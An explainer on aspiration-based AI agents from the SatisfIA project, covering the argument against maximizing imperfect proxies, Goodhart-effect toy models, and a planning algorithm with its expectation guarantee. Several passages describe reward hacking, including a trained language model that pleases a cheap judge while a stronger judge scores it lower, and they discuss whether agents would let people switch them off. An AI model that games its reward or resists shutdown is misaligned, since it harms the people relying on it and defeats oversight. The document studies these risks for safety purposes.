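# Aspiration-based AI agents: meeting targets in expectation instead of maximizing

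## Agents, objectives and the idea of a target that is good enough

An aspiration-based agent is given a range of acceptable results and chooses its actions so that the result falls within that range on average. The standard agent in artificial intelligence research instead chooses the actions with the highest expected score. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and a group of mostly volunteer collaborators worked out the main aspiration-based designs between 2023 and 2025, in a project called SatisfIA. When a score is an imperfect measure of what people want, pursuing the highest score can lead a capable agent to harmful extremes. They hoped that an agent that never seeks the highest score would avoid those extremes.

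The designs keep most of the ordinary mathematics of sequential decisions and change the form of the goal, so the ordinary mathematics comes first.

### Decision problems and rewards

Suppose a household robot has to fetch apples. From home it can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay in. Walking always gets it there. Public transport gets it there with probability 2/3; otherwise the market closes first and the robot comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. This example, from the April 2024 post *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, is a small Markov decision process. Such a process represents a decision problem as states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. It is called "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action.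 The robot uses the process as its world model, a description of how its actions change the world.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that says which action to take in each situation. "Take the bus and, if it arrives in time, buy two packs" is one policy, and "walk, then toss a coin to choose between one pack and two" is another. To compare policies, we need their expected values, which are the averages of their possible results weighted by probability. The bus policy yields six apples with probability 2/3 and none otherwise, so its expected yield is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4 apples, even though no single trip yields four.

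That calculation ran backwards, from the market to the front door, and larger problems can be solved the same way. Under a given policy, the value of a state is the expected gain of the next step plus the expected value of the state that follows. This is called a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If the process is finite and no state can occur twice, a computer can begin at the final states, where no steps remain, and work out the values back to the start. It doesn't have to list all the policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

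None of this determines what the robot should do. The designer usually does that with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent then seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes this as the normal procedure both in dynamic programming, where the agent plans with a known model, and in reinforcement learning, where it learns from experience. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the optimal policy is instead the one with the highest average reward per step, and other versions give later rewards less weight, but in all of them more reward is better by definition.

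### Three goals for one errand

The SatisfIA designs replace the reward function in the Markov decision process with an evaluation metric. This is a measured quantity relevant to the task, such as global mean temperature or a client's body mass, and the designs don't assume that more of it is better. In the errand, the metric is the number of apples the household and robot hold between them. It rises when a merchant hands over a pack and falls when the robot drops some or somebody eats one. The sum of these changes over one task is the Total. It replaces the sum of rewards in the equations, but the agent uses it differently. An aspiration is the value that the expected Total should equal, or the interval or set in which it should lie.

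*Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a post from October 2023, contrasts three kinds of agent by the goals each would have when harvesting apples. Here are the same three goals for the trip to the market, with N = 4.

| Agent | Goal | Policies that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | As many apples as possible | One only: walk and buy two packs (expected Total 6) |
| Satisficer | At least N apples | Any policy with an expected Total between 4 and 6, including the maximizer's |
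| Aspiration-based agent | N apples in expectation | Any policy with an expected Total of exactly 4, which excludes the maximizer's |

Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" into economics in 1956. A satisficing decision maker searches through the alternatives until one reaches an aspiration level, the result he or she regards as good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that Simon meant more than a way to approximate optimizing with less effort, because the behaviour is organized around the aspiration level rather than the optimum.

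A satisficing robot can still come home with six apples, because its goal doesn't penalize the two extra ones. An aspiration-based robot must bring home four in expectation, so it can't do this every time. It can take the bus and buy two packs; walk, then buy two packs with probability 1/3 and one pack with probability 2/3; or walk and buy two packs on two days out of three and stay at home on the third. All of these meet the aspiration, and the SatisfIA designers want to use that freedom to pick whichever looks safest. The freedom depends on the target, though. If the household had asked for six apples in expectation, only the maximizer's policy would qualify, and all three goals would require the same policy.

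Meeting a target in expectation means that the average result over many trials equals the target. In the comments under *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, one reader worried that a powerful agent would go to unreasonable lengths to maximize the likelihood of harvesting the stated number of apples. The reply was that the algorithm looks for a policy with the right average and does not consider the probability of getting exactly that number. This suits a weekly errand. A household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve can set the aspiration to 21 + (5 − x), where x is the present stock. With 8 apples left it asks for 18, and after a bad week it asks for more, so over the months the stock right after shopping stays around 26. For a task that happens once, an average is much less reassuring, since a wild gamble can have the same expected Total as a steady plan. The designers treat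 a small spread as a separate requirement.

An aspiration can be an interval, as when the household allows two apples more or fewer than its target. It can also cover several metrics at once. The November 2023 call for collaborators, *SatisfIA*, describes an AI butler that should make 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80 °C, within ten minutes, for at most $1 worth of resources, and succeed with a probability of at least 95%. The last condition is also a target for an expected value, because if a metric rises by 1 when the task ends in an acceptable state and by 0 otherwise, its expected Total is the probability of success.

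### How the SatisfIA project arose

Heitzig leads a laboratory on game theory and networks of interacting agents at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, and has worked mainly on collective decisions, international coalitions and climate. When the lab began to put some of its limited resources into AI safety, Heitzig argued that powerful agents can bring about very bad states of the world if they optimize for an objective that isn't almost perfectly aligned with human welfare. Nobody can specify welfare well enough to write such an objective; welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree. It is also unclear whether anyone can keep AI systems from becoming powerful. Heitzig concluded that we must try to prevent any powerful AI agent from optimizing for any objective at all.

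This sweeping conclusion depends heavily on the premise about welfare. Someone who thinks a machine could learn a good enough objective from people, without anyone having to write it down, can reject the argument at that premise. In Heitzig's view, designing non-optimizing agents seemed necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a powerful agent with the wrong goals can do great harm even if it optimizes nothing. The agenda therefore also called for limits on how much power any agent, human or artificial, can acquire. A second strand dealt with how groups of people should jointly steer AI systems.

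The first technical work came from a bachelor's internship in 2023, when Clément Dumas spent two months at PIK under Heitzig's supervision. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the resulting blog post, academic report and code repository. Dumas rewrote two standard learning methods, Q-learning and its neural-network version DQN, to aim for a given return instead of the largest one. The new versions looked promising on very simple test problems but fell short on harder ones. A project at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which volunteer teams work on safety research, continued the work from the beginning of 2024.

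By then, Heitzig and Dumas had struggled more with the quirks of learning algorithms than with the aspiration-based policies they wanted to study. After discussions at a virtual safety conference and at the research space FAR Labs, and comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Heitzig dropped learning for the time being and switched to an agent that starts with a good world model and plans with it. He adapted existing algorithms for optimal planning to aspirations, which worked much better.

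In spring 2024 about a dozen people were working on the project for a few hours a week, through AI Safety Camp and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring scheme. The undated SatisfIA website lists about 15 volunteers and a further partner, the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and includes a request for funding. On 28 April 2024 the group published four posts: an introduction, the basic algorithm for one metric, a post on performance and safety criteria, and an outlook. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketched how one might move from a single metric to several, such as the number of apples to buy and the money to spend on them. An appendix on the damage from misaligned optimization followed in July.

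Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver turned the sketch into a full algorithm in August 2024. Their paper, the most developed statement of the approach, appeared in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Algorithmic Decision Theory, and a slightly corrected version is dated 25 February 2025. They prove that their agent brings the expected Totals into the aspiration set if the set is reachable and the world model is correct, finite and free of loops.

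### The working hypotheses

The project rests on six hypotheses, which its members ask readers to accept for the sake of argument. In 2024 they said that the work was exploratory, that they disagreed among themselves and that they had no clear conclusions yet.

The first hypothesis is that no advanced agent should be allowed to aim to maximize a function of the state or history of the world that serves as a proxy for utility, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people value. An agent may still maximize, under constraints, something like the randomness of its own policy, because that is a property of the policy and not of the world. The project uses "maximizer" to mean an agent that takes an objective function and searches for the action with the highest expected value. The ban is about how an agent chooses its actions, so an agent is not a maximizer merely because an observer can afterwards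 invent a function that its behaviour maximizes.

Second, programmers must hard-code the decision algorithm rather than let it emerge from training, so that its properties are known in advance and can be proved. This commits the project to a modular agent, with a world model in one part and the decision rule in another, and rules out a single large neural network that maps observations directly to actions. Of the six hypotheses, this one is furthest from how companies build AI systems, and the members acknowledged that systems based on language models are not modular in this sense. The third hypothesis is that planning should be studied before learning, which means assuming a good world model, solving the problems that arise even then, and turning to learning later.

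The fourth is that some useful safety criteria have little to do with particular human values. Candidates include how much an action changes the environment, how novel the behaviour is, and how drastically the agent could change the world after the action. Such criteria matter a lot because a target such as "four apples" determines little about how the agent reaches it. The fifth is that designers can and should give guarantees about performance and behaviour. The sixth is that the algorithms should remain tractable in large environments, ideally by using step-by-step formulas like Bellman's. This rules out any method that has to scan a large part of all possible policies. Only the last two can be settled mathematically, and the 2024 paper makes some progress on both.

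### The turn to human power

Heitzig's more recent work follows a different design. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) propose an agent that tries to preserve and increase the power of the people around it, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The agent "softly" maximizes a measure of long-term human power by choosing actions at random, with a higher probability for those that score better. Heitzig's team project at AI Safety Camp for January to April 2026 had the same aim.

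The project description repeats the old case against maximizing utility. It suggests that the new objective might be safer because it discourages the agent from seeking power for itself and does not require the agent to know what people want. But the measure of human power is a function of the state of the world, and the agent favours higher values of it. This is consistent with the first hypothesis only if power is not a proxy for utility. The newer agents share the motive of the aspiration-based designs but are not a further version of them, because they have no target range.

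## Why maximizing an imperfect measure can go wrong

Heitzig argues that welfare is hard to specify, that a powerful agent can do harm by maximizing an inexact proxy for it, and that maximizing should therefore be banned. Critics can dispute every step, and the SatisfIA project's own toy models support the claim about harm only under certain conditions.

### The steps of the argument

*Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction* gives four reasons for the claim about welfare. There may be no moral truths that everyone could accept, in which case a safe utility function may not exist. If one exists, people may not find it before powerful AI arrives. Even if they do, it must be put in a form that a computer can evaluate. And the formula might be so complicated that nobody could check whether the agent follows it. Dima and colleagues add that human preferences are hard to learn and to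 combine across the people affected.

For these reasons, an exact formula looks hopeless, but an approximate one might be good enough. How close it has to be depends on what happens when an agent maximizes it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy is too high by the same amount everywhere, it still ranks all options correctly, so maximizing it is harmless. Errors are dangerous when they make bad options look best. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds such options and scores well in a way nobody wanted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most published examples are benign.

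Their theorem nevertheless strongly supports the claim about harm. They study an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a proxy defined on outcomes. They assume that nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, while the current world is worth a good deal. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent then causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, whether in code or as training data. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. Someone who doubts that these assumptions hold in the real world can reject the conclusion.

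The danger of maximizing justifies a ban on it only if no other remedy is good enough. Marklund and colleagues themselves recommend limiting the agent's capabilities instead, and they prove that the right limit yields outcomes that are valuable as well as safe. Other critics reply that the real problem is mismatched goals, whether or not the agent maximizes.

### A shopper with wrong estimates

The project built two toy models of how maximizing a proxy goes wrong. In one, an agent goes to market for a household and divides a fixed budget among k goods. The household's true utility from the amounts x_j is

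u(x) = Σ c_j log x_j,

where c_j expresses how much it values good j. Because of the logarithm, each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. Prices and the size of the budget only add a constant, so what matters is the share f_j of the budget that goes to each good, and the agent has to make Σ c_j log f_j large. The best shares are f_j = c_j/C, where C is the sum of all the c_j. A good that accounts for a third of the total value should get a third of the money.

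The agent doesn't know the true values. It has estimates ĉ_j with sum Ĉ, takes them at face value and spends the share ĉ_j/Ĉ on good j. The household's loss, compared with perfect shopping, is

L = Σ c_j log(c_j/C) − Σ c_j log(ĉ_j/Ĉ) = C · Σ (c_j/C) log[(c_j/C) / (ĉ_j/Ĉ)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated value shares, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the shares are equal. Only the shares matter, so an agent that overrates every good by the same factor loses nothing.

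In one of the project's examples, the household values two goods at 3 and 6, but the agent estimates 0.2 and 1.2. The agent therefore spends 1/7 of the money on the first good when it should spend 1/3. The loss is about 1.03, the same as if the household lost 11% of its budget and spent the rest perfectly. If the agent gave the first good only a thousandth of the money, the loss would rise to 15, equivalent to losing 81% of the budget. The loss grows without limit as the estimated share approaches zero, because the logarithm of the ratio of the correct share to the estimated share does too.

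This unbounded loss depends on the choice of utility function. With log x_j, having none of a good is infinitely bad, which may be true of drinking water but not of apples. With log(1 + x_j), forgetting a good would cause only a limited loss. The loss also measures the distance from perfection, and falling short of perfection need not be harmful. A household with nobody else to do its shopping might be quite happy with an agent that wastes the equivalent of 11% of the budget. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Even a result below that baseline can be trivial, as when a robot knocks over a vase. They judge whether a result is catastrophic by how far it falls from the baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences.

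To estimate the average loss, the modellers assumed that the logarithms of the true values have standard deviation η and the logarithms of the errors ĉ_j/c_j have standard deviation σ. With many goods and small spreads, the expected loss is roughly k · (σ²/2) · e^(η²/2), so it grows with the square of the typical error.

An agent with wrong estimates does worse than one with correct estimates, but maximizing its estimates may still be the best it can do. The Goodhart effect is more than this loss, because past some point a higher proxy score goes with a worse true result. To look for it, the modellers drew many sets of true values, several erroneous estimates of each, and 1,000 random policies for dividing the budget. They ranked the policies by estimated utility and averaged the true utility at each rank.

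With σ = 1, where about a third of the estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 2.7, there was no Goodhart effect. Average true utility rose with rank throughout, from about −50 for the policy ranked 200th from the bottom to about −37 for the top one. With σ = 3, where about a third of the estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 20, it rose until about rank 950 and then fell sharply over the last 50 ranks. In that setting, an agent would have done better by always taking the policy at the 95th percentile than by taking the top-ranked one. The Goodhart effect was also stronger with fewer goods and with goods of more similar value.

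### A utility function guessed from 20 examples

The other toy model resembles how developers train language models on human preferences. A person cares about five quantities, each between −1 and 1. The true utility is a random polynomial, of degree 3 in each quantity, multiplied by a factor that makes it zero at the edges. The person ranks 20 randomly chosen states of the world, with small errors. The agent then looks for a polynomial that reproduces the ranking with the smallest possible sum of absolute coefficient values. A polynomial of this kind has 1,024 coefficients, so 20 ranked examples barely constrain it.

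The modellers ran this 100 times and compared the true and estimated rankings of 1,000 new states. The state with the highest estimated utility was truly among the best 100 in about a quarter of the runs and among the best 500 in about half. In about another quarter, it was among the worst 200. The modellers stress that this is worse than picking a state at random, which would give one of the worst 200 only 20% of the time.

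That comparison is weak because, with 100 runs, blind picking would produce 25 or more such failures about one time in eight. The good results are much less likely to be luck, since the agent landed in the best tenth about 25% of the time, compared with 10% for blind picking. The model shows that maximizing a badly underdetermined proxy is a gamble with large wins and large losses, but not that it is worse on average than choosing blindly.

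Neither model includes an aspiration-based agent. If such an agent had used estimated utility as its metric in the shopping model with σ = 1, any target below the maximum would have given a worse result on average than maximizing. With σ = 3, a target near the 95th percentile would have beaten the maximizer, but whoever set the target would have had to know where the average result peaked.

### The Bayesian reply

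The modellers themselves note a further difficulty, which is that their shopper fully trusts its estimates. A Bayesian shopper would combine the estimates with prior knowledge of how much goods differ in value and how large the errors tend to be. The modellers expect that this shopper would not show the Goodhart effect if its prior knowledge was accurate.

In the shopping model, the Bayesian shopper would spend in proportion to ĉ_j^λ instead of ĉ_j, with λ = η²/(η² + σ²). For η = 1 and σ = 3, λ is 0.1. If one estimate is a thousand times another, the shopper that trusts its estimates spends a thousand times as much on that good, while the Bayesian shopper spends only about twice as much. The Bayesian shopper scores each policy by its average true utility given everything the shopper knows, so the policy with the highest score is also the best one on average. This agent still maximizes, but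 it avoids the problem by treating its evidence differently.

The reply depends on how accurate the prior knowledge is. If the same shopper believes that σ is 1 when it is 3, it uses λ = 0.5 and spends about 32 times as much on the overrated good. The modellers think the Goodhart effect may come back in such cases. Someone who doubts that people can write down welfare may also doubt that they can write down an accurate probability distribution over what welfare might be, though that is a weaker demand. A prior about the listed goods also doesn't help with a good that the list leaves out.

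### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the best-known theorem in this area, which concerns measures that omit things people care about. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot is given a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step to make the proxy as high as possible. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and putting the freed resources into an attribute the proxy counts.

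This need not be bad for people, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least this good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or worse than that level. They prove that optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, there is no such general guarantee. Their example is a system that recommends content. If its proxy counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being, total utility first rises and then falls. The same happens if the proxy counts any other pair of these four attributes.

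*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, criticizes the compactness condition. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so that utility is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the feasible states are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at x = y = 3, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the world started at x = y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to distinguish harm from benefit. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and maximizing a proxy can clearly do damage even when utility has one.

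Neth offers two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every state that is truly best has at least one attribute that the proxy omits and that is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to a best state, though it may still improve on the present one. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's world. Maximizing the proxy then leads to a worse world than doing nothing. Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it is easy to believe for attributes like breathable air. All these results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the damage begins.

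In Neth's example, an agent that has to bring happiness to exactly 3 has no reason to turn all the beauty into more happiness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But it can meet the target with no beauty or with as much as is possible at that level of happiness, about 3.58, so total utility can be anything from 3 to 6.58, depending on how the agent chooses among the states that meet the target.

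Other remedies keep the maximizer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people gain if the robot leaves the attributes omitted from the proxy as they are, or if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough while people keep revising the proxy. Neth objects that revising the proxy this way requires measuring the very things that people used a proxy to avoid measuring. Neth suggests stopping as soon as things get worse, which works only if people notice the decline in time and the agent lets them switch it off.

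### Over-optimized rewards in trained models

The rise and fall also occurs in practice. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions. A cheap AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult health questions.

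Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Constant harshness in the stronger judge can't explain the decline, because it would lower every score by the same amount. The stronger judge is still an AI model, though, and may make other errors. When Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the criteria at each step, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points in the best case, so a less predictable proxy helped but didn't solve the problem.

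How much optimization helps depends on how much the developers know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled this as choosing among random options using M pairwise comparisons. They let the trained model move away from the original one by at most K, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the shopping model. The achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. This formula closely fitted their experiments with language models. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain the data allow by only about 40%, and optimizing harder than the data support risks making the true result worse. They recommend still maximizing the proxy, but setting K according to the amount of data.

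## Meeting a target for one quantity

An agent that doesn't maximize still needs a rule for choosing its actions. The SatisfIA project's simplest rule is for one evaluation metric with one target value. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes this rule for an agent that plans with a known world model.

### The range of reachable results

The agent first has to find out which expected Totals are possible at all. It gets the highest ones from the Bellman equations that a maximizer would use:

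V_max(s) = max over all actions a of Q_max(s, a)

Q_max(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V_max(s′)], summed over all next states s′.

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The Delta, δ(s, a, s′), is the expected change in the metric during that step. V_max(s) is the highest expected Total the agent can still gain from state s, and Q_max(s, a) is the highest if it takes action a now. V_max is 0 in a final state, so the agent can calculate these values backwards from there. Replacing the maximum with a minimum in the same equations gives the lowest values, V_min(s) and Q_min(s, a).

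The feasibility set of a state s is the interval from V_min(s) to V_max(s), and the feasibility set of an action a in that state is the interval from Q_min(s, a) to Q_max(s, a). For the trip to the apple market, the action intervals are as follows.

| Place | Action | Lowest expected Total | Highest expected Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Buy one pack | 3 | 3 |
| Market | Buy two packs | 6 | 6 |
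| Home | Walk to the market | 3 | 6 |
| Home | Take public transport | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 2/3 × 6 = 4 |
| Home | Stay in | 0 | 0 |

The robot can therefore still gain anything from 3 to 6 apples in expectation when it is at the market, and anything from 0 to 6 when it is at home.

So this non-maximizing planner begins by computing a maximizing and a minimizing policy. It uses them only to find the limits of what is feasible, which is compatible with the project's ban on maximizing a proxy for utility, but it still has the maximizing policy available.

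The agent can meet any feasible target e in expectation by choosing randomly between the two extreme policies. It follows the maximizing policy for the whole task with probability (e − V_min)/(V_max − V_min), and otherwise follows the minimizing one. For a target of 2.5 apples the probability is 5/12, so the robot would bring home six apples on five days out of twelve, on average, and stay in on the other seven. No policy has an expected total outside the interval from V_min to V_max, so a target is feasible if and only if it lies in that interval.

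The designers call this guarantee trivial and the method catastrophic for safety. Suppose people ask an agent to restore the pre-industrial climate and use global mean temperature as the metric. The agent might randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities chosen so that the expected temperature matches the target.

They also considered an agent that makes a new random choice at every step between the action with the highest Q_max and the one with the lowest Q_min, using the same probabilities each time. Some probability must give the right average, because the expected Total changes continuously from V_min to V_max as the probability of the high action goes from 0 to 1, but it is unclear how to compute that probability. Every action would also be extreme, even though the Totals over a long task might not be.

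### The algorithm

The project's actual algorithm uses intermediate actions where it can and updates the aspiration as it goes. In a state s with aspiration e(s), it works like this:

1. For every action a, the agent sets an action-aspiration e(s, a), the value in the action's interval that is closest to e(s). If e(s) lies inside the interval, the action-aspiration is e(s) itself. Otherwise it is the nearer end of the interval. The designers call this clipping.
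2. The agent picks an under-achieving action a⁻, whose action-aspiration is at most e(s), and an over-achieving action a⁺, whose action-aspiration is at least e(s).
3. It computes p = [e(s) − e(s, a⁻)] / [e(s, a⁺) − e(s, a⁻)]. With probability p it takes a⁺, and otherwise a⁻. If both action-aspirations equal e(s), any probability will do, and the designers use 1/2.
4. It observes the next state s′ and rescales. The relative position of the action-aspiration in the action's interval is λ = [e(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)] / [Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)]. The new aspiration has the same relative position in the interval of the new state: e(s′) = V_min(s′) + λ · [V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)].

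Suitable actions for step 2 always exist. The interval of the action that attains V_min(s) begins at or below e(s), so clipping can't raise its action-aspiration above e(s). By the symmetric argument, the action that attains V_max(s) can always serve as the over-achieving one.

The algorithm leaves the choice among suitable actions open, so safety criteria can guide it. A reader commenting on *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* suggested that the agent should draw on mostly safe policies above and below the target rather than just use the closest ones, because those might involve optimizing for exactly that number. Heitzig agreed with this summary.

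### The errand with a target of 2.5

Suppose the robot is at home with an aspiration of 2.5 apples. The interval for public transport, [2, 4], contains 2.5, so the action-aspiration for that action is 2.5. The interval for walking, [3, 6], lies above 2.5, so clipping raises the action-aspiration to 3. For staying in, the action-aspiration is 0.

If the robot picks staying in as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one, it walks with probability p = (2.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 5/6 and stays in with probability 1/6. Walking always leads to the market, so the new aspiration there is 3, and the robot buys one pack. The average is 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 0 = 2.5.

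The robot could also pick public transport as the over-achieving action. Its action-aspiration is already 2.5, so p = 1 and the robot takes the bus for certain. The value 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the interval from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the new aspiration is therefore 3.75, a quarter of the way up the market's interval from 3 to 6. If the bus is late, it is 0. Since the bus arrives in time with probability 2/3, the average is again 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5. To get 3.75 apples in expectation at the market, the robot buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4.

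The two routes and the all-or-nothing method have the same average but different spreads:

| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay in | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Take public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.1 |
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 3.0 |

The route that randomizes at home has the smallest spread. The route that begins with a definite action has a larger spread because the outcome of taking the bus is uncertain. Some spread is unavoidable here because the market sells apples only in threes.

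An aspiration of 3.5 lies within the intervals for both walking and public transport. If the robot picks these two as its candidates, it can choose between them with equal probability or any other probabilities. After walking, it aims for 3.5 at the market. After a successful bus trip, it aims for 5.25, to make up for the days when the bus is late.

### Why the aspiration has to change along the way

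If the robot took the bus and kept its original aspiration of 2.5, it could no longer meet it at the market. The closest it could come is one pack, and its average over all trips would be only 2/3 × 3 = 2.

The same problem arises in the control of random processes. *Weak Dynamic Programming for Generalized State Constraints* (2011) explains that a constraint on an expected value doesn't fit step-by-step planning if its level stays fixed, but does if the level changes along the way as a martingale, a random quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. The sum of the aspiration and what the agent has already gained behaves this way. Similarly, the policies in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) take a budget for expected costs as input and output the next action and the next budget. The budget limits costs while the agent pursues rewards,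 whereas the aspiration is the agent's whole goal.

The Delta the agent has just received isn't in the formula for the new aspiration, but it affects the result indirectly because the action's interval includes it and the next state's interval doesn't. If nothing is random, rescaling simply subtracts the Delta from the old aspiration. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If it harvests six on the first day, that action's interval runs from −30 to 42, and 14 lies 44/72 of the way up. The next day's interval runs from −36 to 36, and 44/72 of the way up is 8, so the new aspiration is 14 − 6.

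Rescaling doesn't compensate for good or bad luck. Suppose a neighbour gives the robot two apples or none, each with probability 1/2, and the robot can then buy up to four. With a target of 3, the relative position is 1/2, so the robot aims to buy two apples in either case and ends up with an average of 4 after a gift and 2 without one. Subtraction would work better here, because the robot would buy one apple after a gift and three otherwise, and always have exactly 3. But subtraction can leave a target the robot can't meet, as when it has missed the market and still wants 2.5 apples, whereas rescaling always produces a feasible aspiration.

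### The guarantee and its conditions

The algorithm guarantees that the expected Total equals the initial aspiration. The proof works backwards from the final states, where the only feasible aspiration is 0 and the agent gains 0. For any earlier state, the induction hypothesis is that the agent meets every feasible aspiration from all the states that can follow.

Consider an action a with action-aspiration e(s, a). By the assumption, the agent gains e(s′) in expectation after reaching s′, so its expected Total from here on is

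Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + (1 − λ) · V_min(s′) + λ · V_max(s′)].

The factor λ is the same for every s′, so the sum splits into two parts. By the Bellman equations, these parts equal (1 − λ) · Q_min(s, a) and λ · Q_max(s, a). They add up to e(s, a) because the agent computed λ so that they would.

It remains to go from actions to the state. The agent takes a⁺ with probability p and a⁻ with probability 1 − p, so it expects p · e(s, a⁺) + (1 − p) · e(s, a⁻), and p is the number that makes this equal to e(s). The same argument then covers the state before, and so on back to the start. ∎

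The proof doesn't depend on which candidates the agent picks in step 2, so designers can change the safety criteria without having to prove the guarantee again.

The initial aspiration must be feasible, so the guarantee doesn't cover a request for seven apples. The world must also be finite and free of cycles, or the backward calculation would have no place to start. A robot can still go home and return to the market an hour later, because the state includes the time and the second visit is therefore a new state. A deadline keeps the number of states finite. The designers expect the proof to extend to cycles and unlimited time, but someone would have to check that the expected values still exist.

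The most demanding condition is a correct world model. If public transport arrives in time with probability 1/3, not 2/3 as the agent assumes, the bus route yields 1/3 × 3.75 = 1.25 apples on average, half the target. The error doesn't affect the walking route, so its impact depends on which actions the agent picks. An agent that discovers the error during the task could plan again from its current position, but it can't recover what it has already lost.

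### What a correct average leaves open

The theorem concerns only the expected Total, so a gamble can meet the target as well as a careful policy does. For example, SatisfIA's website recommends asking a climate-managing AI to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global economic output. If "keep" refers to the expected value, an even chance of 10 degrees of cooling or 12 degrees of warming meets the temperature part of that request, since the average is one degree of warming.

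The algorithm is less extreme than the all-or-nothing method because clipping keeps the Total as close to the target as the chosen action allows. But if clipping puts the action-aspiration at either end of the action's interval, λ is 0 or 1 and every later aspiration is also at the end of its interval, so the agent behaves exactly like a minimizer or a maximizer from then on.

The robot that walked to the market with an aspiration of 3 was already minimizing, which is harmless when it means buying one pack. The robot can also end up maximizing. Suppose the household could also order a fixed crate of nine apples and wanted five in expectation. The robot might pick the crate and public transport, with the aspiration for public transport clipped to 4. It would order the crate with probability 1/5 and take the bus with probability 4/5. Whenever the bus arrived, it would buy as many apples as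 it could, so if maximizing is dangerous, the agent would be dangerous on four days out of five.

The designers considered replacing clipping with rescaling in step 1 as well, so that an action-aspiration would have the same relative position in the action's interval as e(s) has in the state's. Rescaling avoids the ends of the intervals more reliably, but they chose clipping because rescaling makes results vary more. Suppose an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and wants one in total. With rescaling, the action-aspirations on the first day are 0.5 for not buying and 1.5 for buying, so the agent tosses a coin. On the second day its aspiration is 0.5 whatever it did before, so it tosses a coin again and ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With clipping, both action-aspirations on the first day are 1, and the agent always ends up with one apple.

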